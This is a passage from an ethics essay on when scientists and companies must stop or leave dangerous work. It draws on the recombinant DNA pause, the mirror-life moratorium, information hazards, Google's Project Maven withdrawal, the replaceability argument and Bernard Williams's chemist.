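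A company could build its assistant so that nobody, including its own staff, can see harmful patterns in the conversations, and then say that it did so to protect privacy. Lange argues that whether this reduces the company's duty to monitor depends on its actual reason. Choosing the design for the sake of privacy legitimately limits how much monitoring the company owes, but choosing it to avoid learning what the company had a duty to learn evades that duty. He relies on documented procedures to let reviewers see which reason the company acted on.

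This is right in principle but harder to apply than he suggests. A company may sincerely value privacy and also be relieved that it won't have to read about its users' breakdowns, and its lawyers can make sure that only the first reason appears in the documents. It would help to ask whether the company could have detected the harm without exposing anyone's conversations, for example by surveying volunteers. If it could have and didn't try, privacy doesn't explain its ignorance. Monitoring has its own dangers, and Lange admits that a company able to see what users can't see about themselves gains power over them.

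His argument doesn't easily apply to 3M. He limits it to commercial AI assistants that people use over a long period and that a company continues to host, and to duties owed to users. Most people with PFOS in their blood had never relied on 3M to look after them, and many had never knowingly bought its products. A duty to find out what PFOS was doing to them has to come from 3M's contribution to the hazard. That basis is simpler, and it would also cover people harmed by an AI assistant they never used.

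Lange allows that fiduciary duties may bind as long as the relationship lasts, which leaves open what a company owes after it shuts an assistant down. The company no longer has new conversations to monitor, but it may have years of old ones that could show whether the assistant harmed people who still need help. Deleting them would protect users' privacy but destroy that evidence. By Lange's reasoning, whether the company may delete them depends partly on its motive.

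## Biologists who stopped: recombinant DNA and mirror life

3M stopped making PFOS only after finding it in the blood of the general public, but biologists have at least twice stopped a line of research before anyone had made what they feared. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) and later resumed them under agreed rules. Fifty years later, researchers who had hoped to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules gave up that goal without setting a date for returning to it.

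### Paul Berg's tumour-virus experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. One of Berg's students described the plan at a summer course in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and a cancer researcher there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's guts and carry the tumour genes with them.

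Berg was annoyed at first. But he asked other scientists about the risk, found that nobody could rule it out, and put off the step that involved bacteria. He continued the rest of the work, and in 1972 his team published a method for joining SV40 DNA to other DNA in a test tube.

By the following year other researchers had found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and grow them in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had put off, so he could no longer prevent the danger just by holding back. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists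 had assessed the dangers better or found a way to keep the new molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

### Asilomar and the rules that ended the pause

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 140 people came, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed that most of the postponed experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few were still too dangerous. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria that could barely live outside a test tube. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules that sorted experiments by risk and assigned each group a level of containment.

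Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the historian Luis Campos thinks people remember Asilomar too fondly. They often praise it as a model of scientists governing themselves, but technical questions took up most of the meeting, and hardly anyone discussed the people the technology would affect. According to Campos, the scientists began to set guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability.

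The public had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents heard evidence. The residents recommended letting the research continue with some extra precautions, which shows that people living near a laboratory won't always vote to close it.

The NIH wrote its rules before anyone had much evidence about the danger. Later in the 1970s, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules.

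### The plan to build a mirror cell

Many biological molecules have a handedness, or *chirality*. They can exist in two forms that, like a pair of gloves, are mirror images and not interchangeable. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Chemists can make the opposite forms, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes bind them poorly and take much longer to break them down.

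A mirror bacterium would contain the mirror image of every chiral molecule in an ordinary bacterium. Nobody has made one, or even built an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

In February 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool. (*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, puts the meeting in 2018 with 80 or 90 people, but also reports that nobody objected.) According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the NSF then awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist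 at the University of Minnesota, was one of the four recipients. Funders in China and Europe supported similar projects.

In a 1992 letter to *Science*, which Smith (2025) quoted in his *Opening remarks* to a workshop, the writers had already warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. They wanted anyone planning to make it to consider the matter in detail before starting. Yet the 2019 meeting included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists, as Glass later admitted. He also said that the chemists and the biologists didn't know how far the other group had got.

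An attributionist would probably not blame the scientists for their ignorance, since people who plan to deploy something "safely" aren't indifferent to danger. But the letter was twenty-seven years old by then, and someone should have invited an immunologist to the meeting. The NSF seems more at fault than any one scientist there, because it was deciding what to fund and could have asked experts from other fields to review the idea.

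### How Adamala changed her mind

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risks in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophes. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one.

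Colleagues had meanwhile asked Adamala what a mirror cell would do if it got into a body or a river. She thought she could answer them, then found that she couldn't. She had assumed that the immune system would detect any invader, and hadn't known how much that detection depends on molecular handedness. She joined Relman and others in a working group that spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to prove the danger wasn't real. Vaughn Cooper, a biologist in the group, told The New York Times (2024), "We've all done our best to shoot it down. And we failed."

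Adamala and her colleagues chose not to renew their grant. She had checked her suspicion with people who knew more than she did and stopped when they confirmed it, which is close to what a person in her position ought to do. Her team hadn't made much progress towards a mirror cell, so stopping fulfilled nearly all of her duty from contribution. Glass was in a harder position because he had spent about twenty years learning to build ordinary synthetic cells, and the same methods might one day produce a mirror cell. He told Ornes that he started "feeling ill" as he went through the arguments.

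### The warning of December 2024

In December 2024 the group published its conclusions in a 38-author paper in *Science*, with a separate 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue roughly as follows.

A mirror bacterium couldn't digest most of the sugars and proteins around it, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow well on such nutrients alone, so a mirror version should too. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them, recognising them partly by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut up, a step the immune system relies on to identify an invader, and they haven't reliably triggered antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body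 until it killed its host. In soil or water, the viruses that infect bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and plants.

The working group considered making mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories. This might prevent an accidental escape, though evolution or human error could defeat it. It would do little against misuse, because removing the safeguard from an existing mirror bacterium would be comparatively easy. Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects and governments to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome, while leaving research on useful mirror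 molecules alone.

In February 2025, at another Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless later research "convincingly demonstrates" that the dangers would not be severe. Two of the scientists behind the 2024 warning reported the statement in Think Global Health and added that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

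UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a worldwide moratorium. On 28 July 2026 the US government released a policy against funding dangerous biological research, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy rules out funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, and such a ban would take new legislation, according to CITI Program, a provider of research-ethics training. As of October 2026 there is no binding global ban. Experts discussed the question again in Singapore in late September, but scientists still disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium they should stop, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

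### Scientists who doubt the danger

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He has urged colleagues not to let speculation guide their decisions. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said he thinks a mirror bacterium would compete badly with ordinary ones and wouldn't survive well. Even Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the 2024 warning, has said an escaped mirror organism would probably starve.

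Some of the doubts concern the immune system. Glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the evidence that they would evade the immune system is less certain.

A person could accept most of these doubts and still think that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, because we would lose so little by giving it up. Chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs by other means. If a project offers hardly any benefit, even a small chance of an irreversible disaster makes the risk unreasonable. In Heather Douglas's account of recklessness, whether a risk is unreasonable is left to the people involved to judge.

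Giving up the earlier steps would mean losing more benefits. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome might produce long mirror proteins for medicine much more efficiently than chemists can. It would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Adamala would stop before that point, Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing, and Kay has said he is undecided. In this dual-use problem, the likelihood of disaster matters a great deal. Esvelt argues that no small economic gain could justify risking humanity's future. Taken alone, though, his argument might also rule out ordinary synthetic cells, which the 2024 warning supports continuing to study.

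### When a pause meets the duty

People who pause a project intend to start again, so they owe others some account of what will have changed by then. The two cases suggest that a pause meets the duty if:

- those who pause state the question they need to answer before resuming;
- someone does the work needed to answer it;
- rivals who could create the same hazard stop too;
- a rule, agreed beforehand, says what would allow the work to restart and who decides.

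Without a stated question, a pause may only change the date, like the postponed crime in New York's law on accomplices. Waiting doesn't make an experiment any safer either, so somebody has to study the danger or build a safeguard. The rule for restarting matters because people who have stopped work they love will be tempted to accept a weak answer. (AI companies that announced pauses in 2026 have to meet the same tests.)

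The condition about rivals works differently from the others. A team that stops has ended its own contribution, even if no one else does. But if others continue, the hazard may arrive anyway, and the team may still have a duty from capacity to try to persuade them to stop. The team doesn't fully control whether they listen, so it can have done all it owed even if the pause fails.

Berg and his colleagues did well by these standards. In their letter, they said which experiments worried them and why, and by most accounts laboratories everywhere observed the pause. This was easier because few people had the necessary skills in 1974 and many of them depended on the same funders. The scientists did much less to find out how dangerous the experiments were before restarting them. But under the terms of their letter, the pause could also end once there were ways to keep the new molecules from spreading,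 and they found some. That reduced the risk even though nobody could yet say how large it was. The weakest part of the pause was the decision to end it, because scientists who wanted to resume had most of the influence over the rules and people outside the laboratories had very little.

The 2012 pause in bird-flu research was less satisfactory. After two teams had made the H5N1 virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for sixty days to explain its benefits and let governments discuss the risks. They extended the pause to a year, but they had initially set an end date without naming a question to settle before resuming, and the results that worried people most already existed.

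Mirror life fits the conditions less easily. Its critics have asked whether a mirror organism could escape the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Researchers can partly answer this without making one, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has listed such experiments and offers grants for them. But nobody can confirm how a mirror bacterium would fare in a forest or a lake without creating one. Evidence can therefore strengthen the case for stopping more easily than it can end the stop. If immune cells ignored the mirror molecules, people would have more reason to worry, but if the cells attacked them, the ecological danger would still be unsettled.

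This is probably close to a ban with a condition nobody can meet. That isn't a serious objection when the benefits are small and the harm would be permanent. Scientists who stop for good have no duty to set a date for restarting. It would still help to say who would judge any reassuring evidence, because Zhu and Esvelt will interpret "compelling" and "convincingly" differently.

An open-ended stop has to last as the technology improves and the people who agreed to it retire. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments must act before anyone succeeds, because afterward it may be impossible to prevent the harm. They note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, though those laboratories may have since dropped their plans. They want the United States to work with China on joint restraint,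 and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that someone else is trying. This promise is reasonable even if no other country makes it. Rotblat at first hoped that building the bomb would deter Hitler, but a country that made a mirror bacterium would gain no protection from another country's and might kill its own people.

Adamala's later research shows how hard it is to say what such a stop covers. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. On Science Friday, Adamala called it "the wimpiest system you can imagine" and said she didn't think it was alive. But she and her co-authors had written in 2024 that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, and can make mirror versions of those parts, they could build a mirror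 bacterium in the same way. Her research helps scientists learn to build the ordinary bacterium.

She has a good defence. Ordinary synthetic cells could teach scientists a great deal about disease and the origins of life, and if a bacterium built this way escaped, natural viruses and predators would attack it. Without mirror parts, nobody can use the method to make mirror life. But this defence depends on other people not making the parts, so she has more reason than most scientists to press for limits on them. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass ask for measures to stop anyone from making large mirror molecules, such as genomes, to create mirror life.

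### Warning people without showing them what to build

Adamala could have dropped the project quietly, as Rotblat did. Scientists elsewhere might then have kept working towards a mirror cell without knowing the danger. But a malicious person can learn from a public warning that a terrible weapon may be possible, and roughly what it would take to make it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* describes this kind of problem. An *information hazard* is the risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just an idea, such as the thought that a certain weapon could work. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to something already public can be dangerous. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that he and his associates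 had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

The idea of mirror life had been in print since 1992, so the main risk in publishing the 2024 warning was that it would attract attention. Its details also carried some risk. Governments can't restrict the ingredients of a mirror bacterium unless someone tells them what the ingredients are, but anyone trying to build one could use the same list to learn some of what they would need to make.

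The scientists had several reasons to publish anyway. They thought well-meaning researchers would probably end up creating mirror life if nobody raised the alarm, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Glass imagined a future drug company that promises its mirror organisms can't escape and asks everyone to trust it. A private warning to a few colleagues in 2024 wouldn't have reached that company. Adamala said there was still time for a global conversation and that the paper was meant to start one, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported. Secrecy could also have kept the group from finding out if its fears were mistaken. The plant biologist Jonathan Jones, a co-author, said in a statement from his laboratory, TSL, that they hoped to start a broader conversation "to scrutinize these findings".

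Kalra and colleagues add that secrecy wouldn't work, because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and that it would make countries suspect each other. Leo Szilard had a similar problem in 1939, when he asked other physicists not to publish measurements relevant to an atomic bomb. Secrecy could protect people only if everyone with such results kept quiet, and a team in Paris published anyway.

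These reasons are persuasive for mirror life mostly because making it would take a large, well-funded laboratory at least ten years, and such laboratories depend on funders and governments that can respond to a warning. A terrorist who read the same article could do little with it yet. As the technology becomes cheaper, more people will be able to misuse the information, so warning early is safer than warning late. But Noema quotes George Church, a Harvard geneticist and co-author, as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If he is right, staying silent would conceal less information, but a public warning would also be riskier than the ten-year estimate suggests.

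Ellington questions the value of raising the alarm so far ahead, and the alarm does some harm if people come to fear every drug with "mirror" in its name. It still seems worth raising, provided that scientists keep explaining the difference between a molecule and an organism that can reproduce.

The balance would be different for a hazard that one person could make in a garage next month. The discoverer could then meet the duty to warn by giving the details to a health agency and telling the public only what it needs to stay safe. The mirror-life group did something similar on a larger scale. Its members tested the argument privately with experts who might refute it, then briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publishing. They later organised meetings and helped found a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to keep working on the problem. The scientists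 who wrote to *Science* in 1992 had also described the danger in print, but the NSF still funded the work 27 years later.

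## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage under Project Maven, and the company decided not to renew it. Other companies carried on with the project. A biologist who stops working on mirror bacteria can hope that nobody else will make them, but people who leave a military project usually expect someone to take their place. If they are right, it isn't obvious that leaving does any good, or that they have a duty to leave.

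### The contract and the protest

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017. Its analysts had more drone video than they could watch, and the project's first task was to develop software to pick out objects such as vehicles. Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* that Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor also expected the technology "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

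Google let the military use TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, and helped apply it. The company said that the system flagged images for a person to review, handled only unclassified data and was "for non-offensive uses only". Many employees first heard of the project from a post on an internal mailing list, about a week before Conger and Cameron (2018) broke the story in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

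More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied in the letter that once Google had delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full letter. About a dozen employees resigned over the project's ethics, Google's lack of openness and its treatment of people who raised concerns, according to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*.

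On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not seek another contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report that Boing Boing quoted in *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Google would keep working on Maven until the existing contract ended in 2019, The Next Web reported in *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). If the employees were right about the danger, it is hard to see why another year of the work was acceptable, unless Google thought breaking its contract would be worse.

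### The companies that carried on

Jack Poulson, who investigates technology contracts, found records suggesting that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in when Google left, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. In December 2019, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had replaced Google. But in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts that anyone simply "took over" from Google, because public records don't make clear what Amazon and Microsoft continued to do. The employees' letter had already mentioned both companies as participants in April 2018.

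The project grew far beyond sorting objects in drone footage. It led to the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, as CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In an interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Maven, the Carnegie Endowment describes how the pilot project eventually led to choosing targets from live video. A Lawfare review of her book mentions reports that Maven's software supported American forces in the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, both in the first half of 2026. Google's departure didn't stop Maven, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether it slowed the project.

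### The weapons pledge and its removal

Shortly after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI principles. It said it would not pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google still allowed itself to do other work for the military.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason in a blog post he co-wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That July, Google was one of four AI companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026) found from contract records that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In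 December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that ran on Google's Gemini models. The platform had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, for "any lawful government purpose". On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, they argued that Google's own people couldn't know how the military was using the models for such work. This matters for duties that depend on knowledge, because a company in this position might never learn of the harm it was helping to cause.

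The contract states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI thinks "not intended for" has no legal force, according to The Decoder. Google says that giving access to its commercial models without custom work is a responsible way to support national security. It also dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources, according to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*.

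### If others will do the work anyway

*Replaceability* is the fact that someone else will do the work if one refuses or leaves. People who want to stay on a dangerous project often appeal to it, and one can set out their argument like this:

1. A company has a duty to leave a dangerous project only if leaving would prevent harm.
2. If this company leaves, another will do the same work in the same way.
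3. So the project will do as much harm without this company as with it.
4. So leaving would prevent no harm.
5. So this company has no duty to leave.

The Google employees anticipated a similar argument in 2018. They wrote that the presence of Microsoft and Amazon didn't make Maven "any less risky for Google", whose reputation depended on its users' trust. This reply concerns Google's interests, and someone could accept it and still think leaving would do nothing for people under the drones. The employees came closer to a moral reply when they added that Google couldn't "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies.

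Whether the second step is true depends on who the replacement is and how soon it can start. Suppose a military will use an image-recognition tool for three years. If a careful company stays to run it, the tool's mistakes will lead to ten additional civilian deaths a year, or 30 in total.

| What happens if the company leaves | Deaths over three years | Compared with staying |
|---|---|---|
| An equally careful company takes over at once | 3 × 10 = 30 | No change |
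| A less careful company takes over at once, and its mistakes kill 15 people a year | 3 × 15 = 45 | 15 more |
| An equally careful company takes over after a year's gap | 2 × 10 = 20 | 10 fewer |

The replaceability argument works as stated only if the replacement is equally careful and starts at once. The company has a reason to stay if the replacement would be less careful, and a reason to leave if it would be slow to start. These effects can cancel out. If the replacement needs a year to start and then causes 15 deaths a year, 30 people die over three years whether the company stays or leaves.

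The company has to decide before it knows who will replace it. If it puts the chances of the three outcomes at 50, 30 and 20 percent, it should expect leaving to cause 0.3 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 more deaths. If it thinks a gap is much more likely, with chances of 30, 20 and 50 percent, it should expect leaving to save two lives. A company that wants to keep a contract can easily convince itself that the first estimates are right.

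Analysts also make mistakes when they watch the footage without the tool, and these sums leave out any deaths that result. If those mistakes killed 12 people a year, a year's gap would mean 12 + 20 = 32 deaths, and leaving would make things slightly worse. A gap can save lives only if the tool does more harm than whatever people would use instead.

### Which outcome was likely for Maven

Google's announcement gave the Pentagon at least seven months to find other suppliers, which made a gap in supply less likely. The Pentagon has since made its AI suppliers easier to replace. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing" (Android Authority, *Google is back in the defense business*, 2026). By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies about using AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations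 Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

There is some recent evidence that less careful suppliers can benefit when others hold out. In February 2026 the Pentagon excluded the AI company Anthropic, which had demanded contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Two months later Google accepted its classified contract without a veto. It also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked, whereas OpenAI said it had kept full control of its own. Google might well have signed the same terms if Anthropic had stayed, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's position made anything worse. (People make a related argument for careful AI developers to stay ahead of careless ones, which bears on Anthropic's pledge to pause.)

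A careful company that stays does some good only if it can affect how people use its product. Google could test its models and warn the Pentagon about their weaknesses, but it can do little else without a veto or the ability to see classified work. An employee who stays has the same problem. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight arrangements before the April deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published under the name TurnTrout, he writes that Hassabis referred him to two policy staff, who did nothing with the proposal. He resigned after Google signed.

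Google could have replaced any of the dozen employees who resigned in 2018, and no single signature on the letter made much difference, but the protest as a whole changed the company's decision. If every employee had reasoned that she was replaceable, nobody would have signed, and Google would probably have kept the contract.

### Why the argument fails for contributors

Even if a company is sure that another would replace it, that removes its duty to leave only if the duty is one to prevent harm. Criminal law doesn't excuse helpers because someone else would have helped. Paul Formella, who kept watch during the theft of exams at his school, could not have escaped conviction by showing that another student would have kept watch instead.

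Replaceability is a good argument against a duty to leave only when that duty comes from capacity. A duty from capacity requires people to prevent harm, and if leaving prevents none, they should look for something that does, such as a warning. A duty from contribution also requires them to stop helping, and a willing replacement doesn't change what they themselves are doing. A replacement doesn't change who owes repair, either. If Google's software mistakes a farmer's truck for a fighter's and the military bombs it, the farmer's family has a claim on Google that it wouldn't have if another company had supplied the software.

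Someone could still ask why it matters who contributes if the same people die either way.

### Bernard Williams's chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known answer in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, who has a doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. That is partly why he wants George there.

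Utilitarians think people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, so the answer looks easy to them. George should accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong. He also objected to how quickly utilitarians reach it, since they treat George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to weigh.

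Williams argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what others do. Utilitarians deny this because they hold that a person is as responsible for harm he fails to prevent as for harm he causes. Williams thought that some of a person's projects and commitments are so central that they make his life his own. If George must drop these commitments whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's *integrity*, meaning the connection between a person's actions and his deepest convictions.

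Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth, who will die either way. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, but that this was less obvious than utilitarians make it seem.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can reply that George's integrity would harm other people. If the zealous chemist finishes a nerve agent two years sooner, George's staying true to himself does little for the people it kills. Depth of commitment cannot be what matters, since a fanatic may be just as committed to building the weapon. George's commitment seems to deserve respect mainly because it is a commitment against killing people, and if so, it is odd for him to honour it in a way that gets more people killed.

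Consequentialists can also accept much of what Williams wanted. Peter Railton argued in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) that a consequentialist needn't calculate before every act, and may do better by having firm attachments that sometimes lead to a worse result. A policy of refusing weapons work could be one such attachment. Anyone who will build a weapon because a worse person might is very easy to recruit, since the recruiter only has to describe the worse person. George badly needs the money, and he hears about his rival from the man offering him the job.

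This reply gives George a good reason to refuse in most cases, though Williams would have said it was the wrong reason. It doesn't cover a case in which George has strong evidence that taking the job would save thousands of lives, where refusing would be hard to defend. But he could save those lives only by working more slowly than his rival, so he would have to go to work every day intending to do the job badly, and he could hardly tell his employer.

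Williams's argument applies more naturally to Google's employees than to Google. Convictions can hold a person's life together, but a company has no such life, and competition led Google to withdraw the pledge that came closest to a conviction. It had faced competition for military work in 2018 too. Its employees can have commitments like George's, and some have asked for a way to keep them without resigning. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind staff who were trying to form a union in May 2026 wanted each person to have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds. Such a right would have helped George if the laboratory had offered him other chemistry work, but the laboratory could still have given the weapons work to his rival.

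### Companies with spattered hands

More than 1,000 companies stopped or reduced their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *Let Slip the Dogs of Commerce* (2024), the philosopher Tadhg Ó Laoghaire rejects the two usual arguments for leaving.

The instrumental argument is that companies should leave because leaving helps to stop the war. Ó Laoghaire replies that it isn't obvious that companies' exit from Russia has hampered its war effort. Nobody knows, either, what would happen in the long run if companies routinely left countries that go to war. His doubt resembles the worry about replaceability, because if competitors or buyers take over a company's business, its exit has probably deprived the army of very little.

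According to the clean-hands argument, a company should leave to avoid taking part in the wrong, whatever its exit achieves. Ó Laoghaire thinks this misdescribes the choice. A company that stays in a country at war may do some good there while contributing indirectly to a grave wrong, which he calls having *spattered hands*. For example, a firm that sells insulin in such a country helps to pay for the war through its taxes, but its customers need the insulin and may have had no say in the invasion. Leaving is sometimes right, but staying can be the lesser evil even though it involves the company in the wrong.

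This fits Google's ordinary business with the Pentagon better than it fits Maven. A company that provides email to an army contributes indirectly to whatever the army does. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage contributes much more directly to a strike, so it has to do more good to justify supplying it. Google could argue that better image recognition prevents attacks on the wrong truck. That argument would be serious if Google could check whether the military was using the software that way.

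### The UN guidance on leaving

In August 2023 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts*, a note for companies deciding whether to stay somewhere with serious human rights problems. The note is not binding, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Geopolitics and conflict*. The UN's deputy human rights chief has said there is "no one-size-fits-all solution", according to IHRB's *UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights speaking at Responsible Business*.

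UNEP FI's *Responsible exit considerations*, a summary for banks and investors, recommends three steps before leaving. A company should look for ways to increase its leverage, meaning its power to change what the other party does, for instance by acting with other firms. It should give the other party a reasonable time to fix the problem, and less time if the harm is severe. It should also consult experts and the people affected to find out what harm its exit would do, since workers may lose their jobs, or abuses may get worse once nobody is pressing for change. If the company sells its stake, it should check that the buyer is willing and able to protect people.

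The last task is a way to find out whether the replacement will be careful. Under the guidance, a company can't assume that leaving is harmless, or use possible harm as an excuse to stay for ever. Campaigners who want companies to leave Russia have also used the guidance. B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving* argues that companies can reduce the harm their exit does and still go. It also cites the UN office's view that paying taxes to a government doesn't by itself make a company "involved with" that government's abuses, so the insulin seller would need to look at more than its tax bill.

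By these standards, Google should have asked in 2018 what limits it could get the Pentagon to accept, perhaps jointly with Microsoft and Amazon. It should also have asked who would run the software next and what that company needed to know. Greene's reported explanation for leaving was about damage to Google. If Google's engineers had learned which objects the software tended to misidentify, they owed that information to whoever took over, because people on the ground could die from the same mistakes. Sharing it might have improved a weapon, as some of the employees who wanted Google out of "the business of war" might have objected, but a list of known errors is closer to a warning than to further development. Google was also already planning to keep working on the software until 2019.

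## AI researchers who resign and warn

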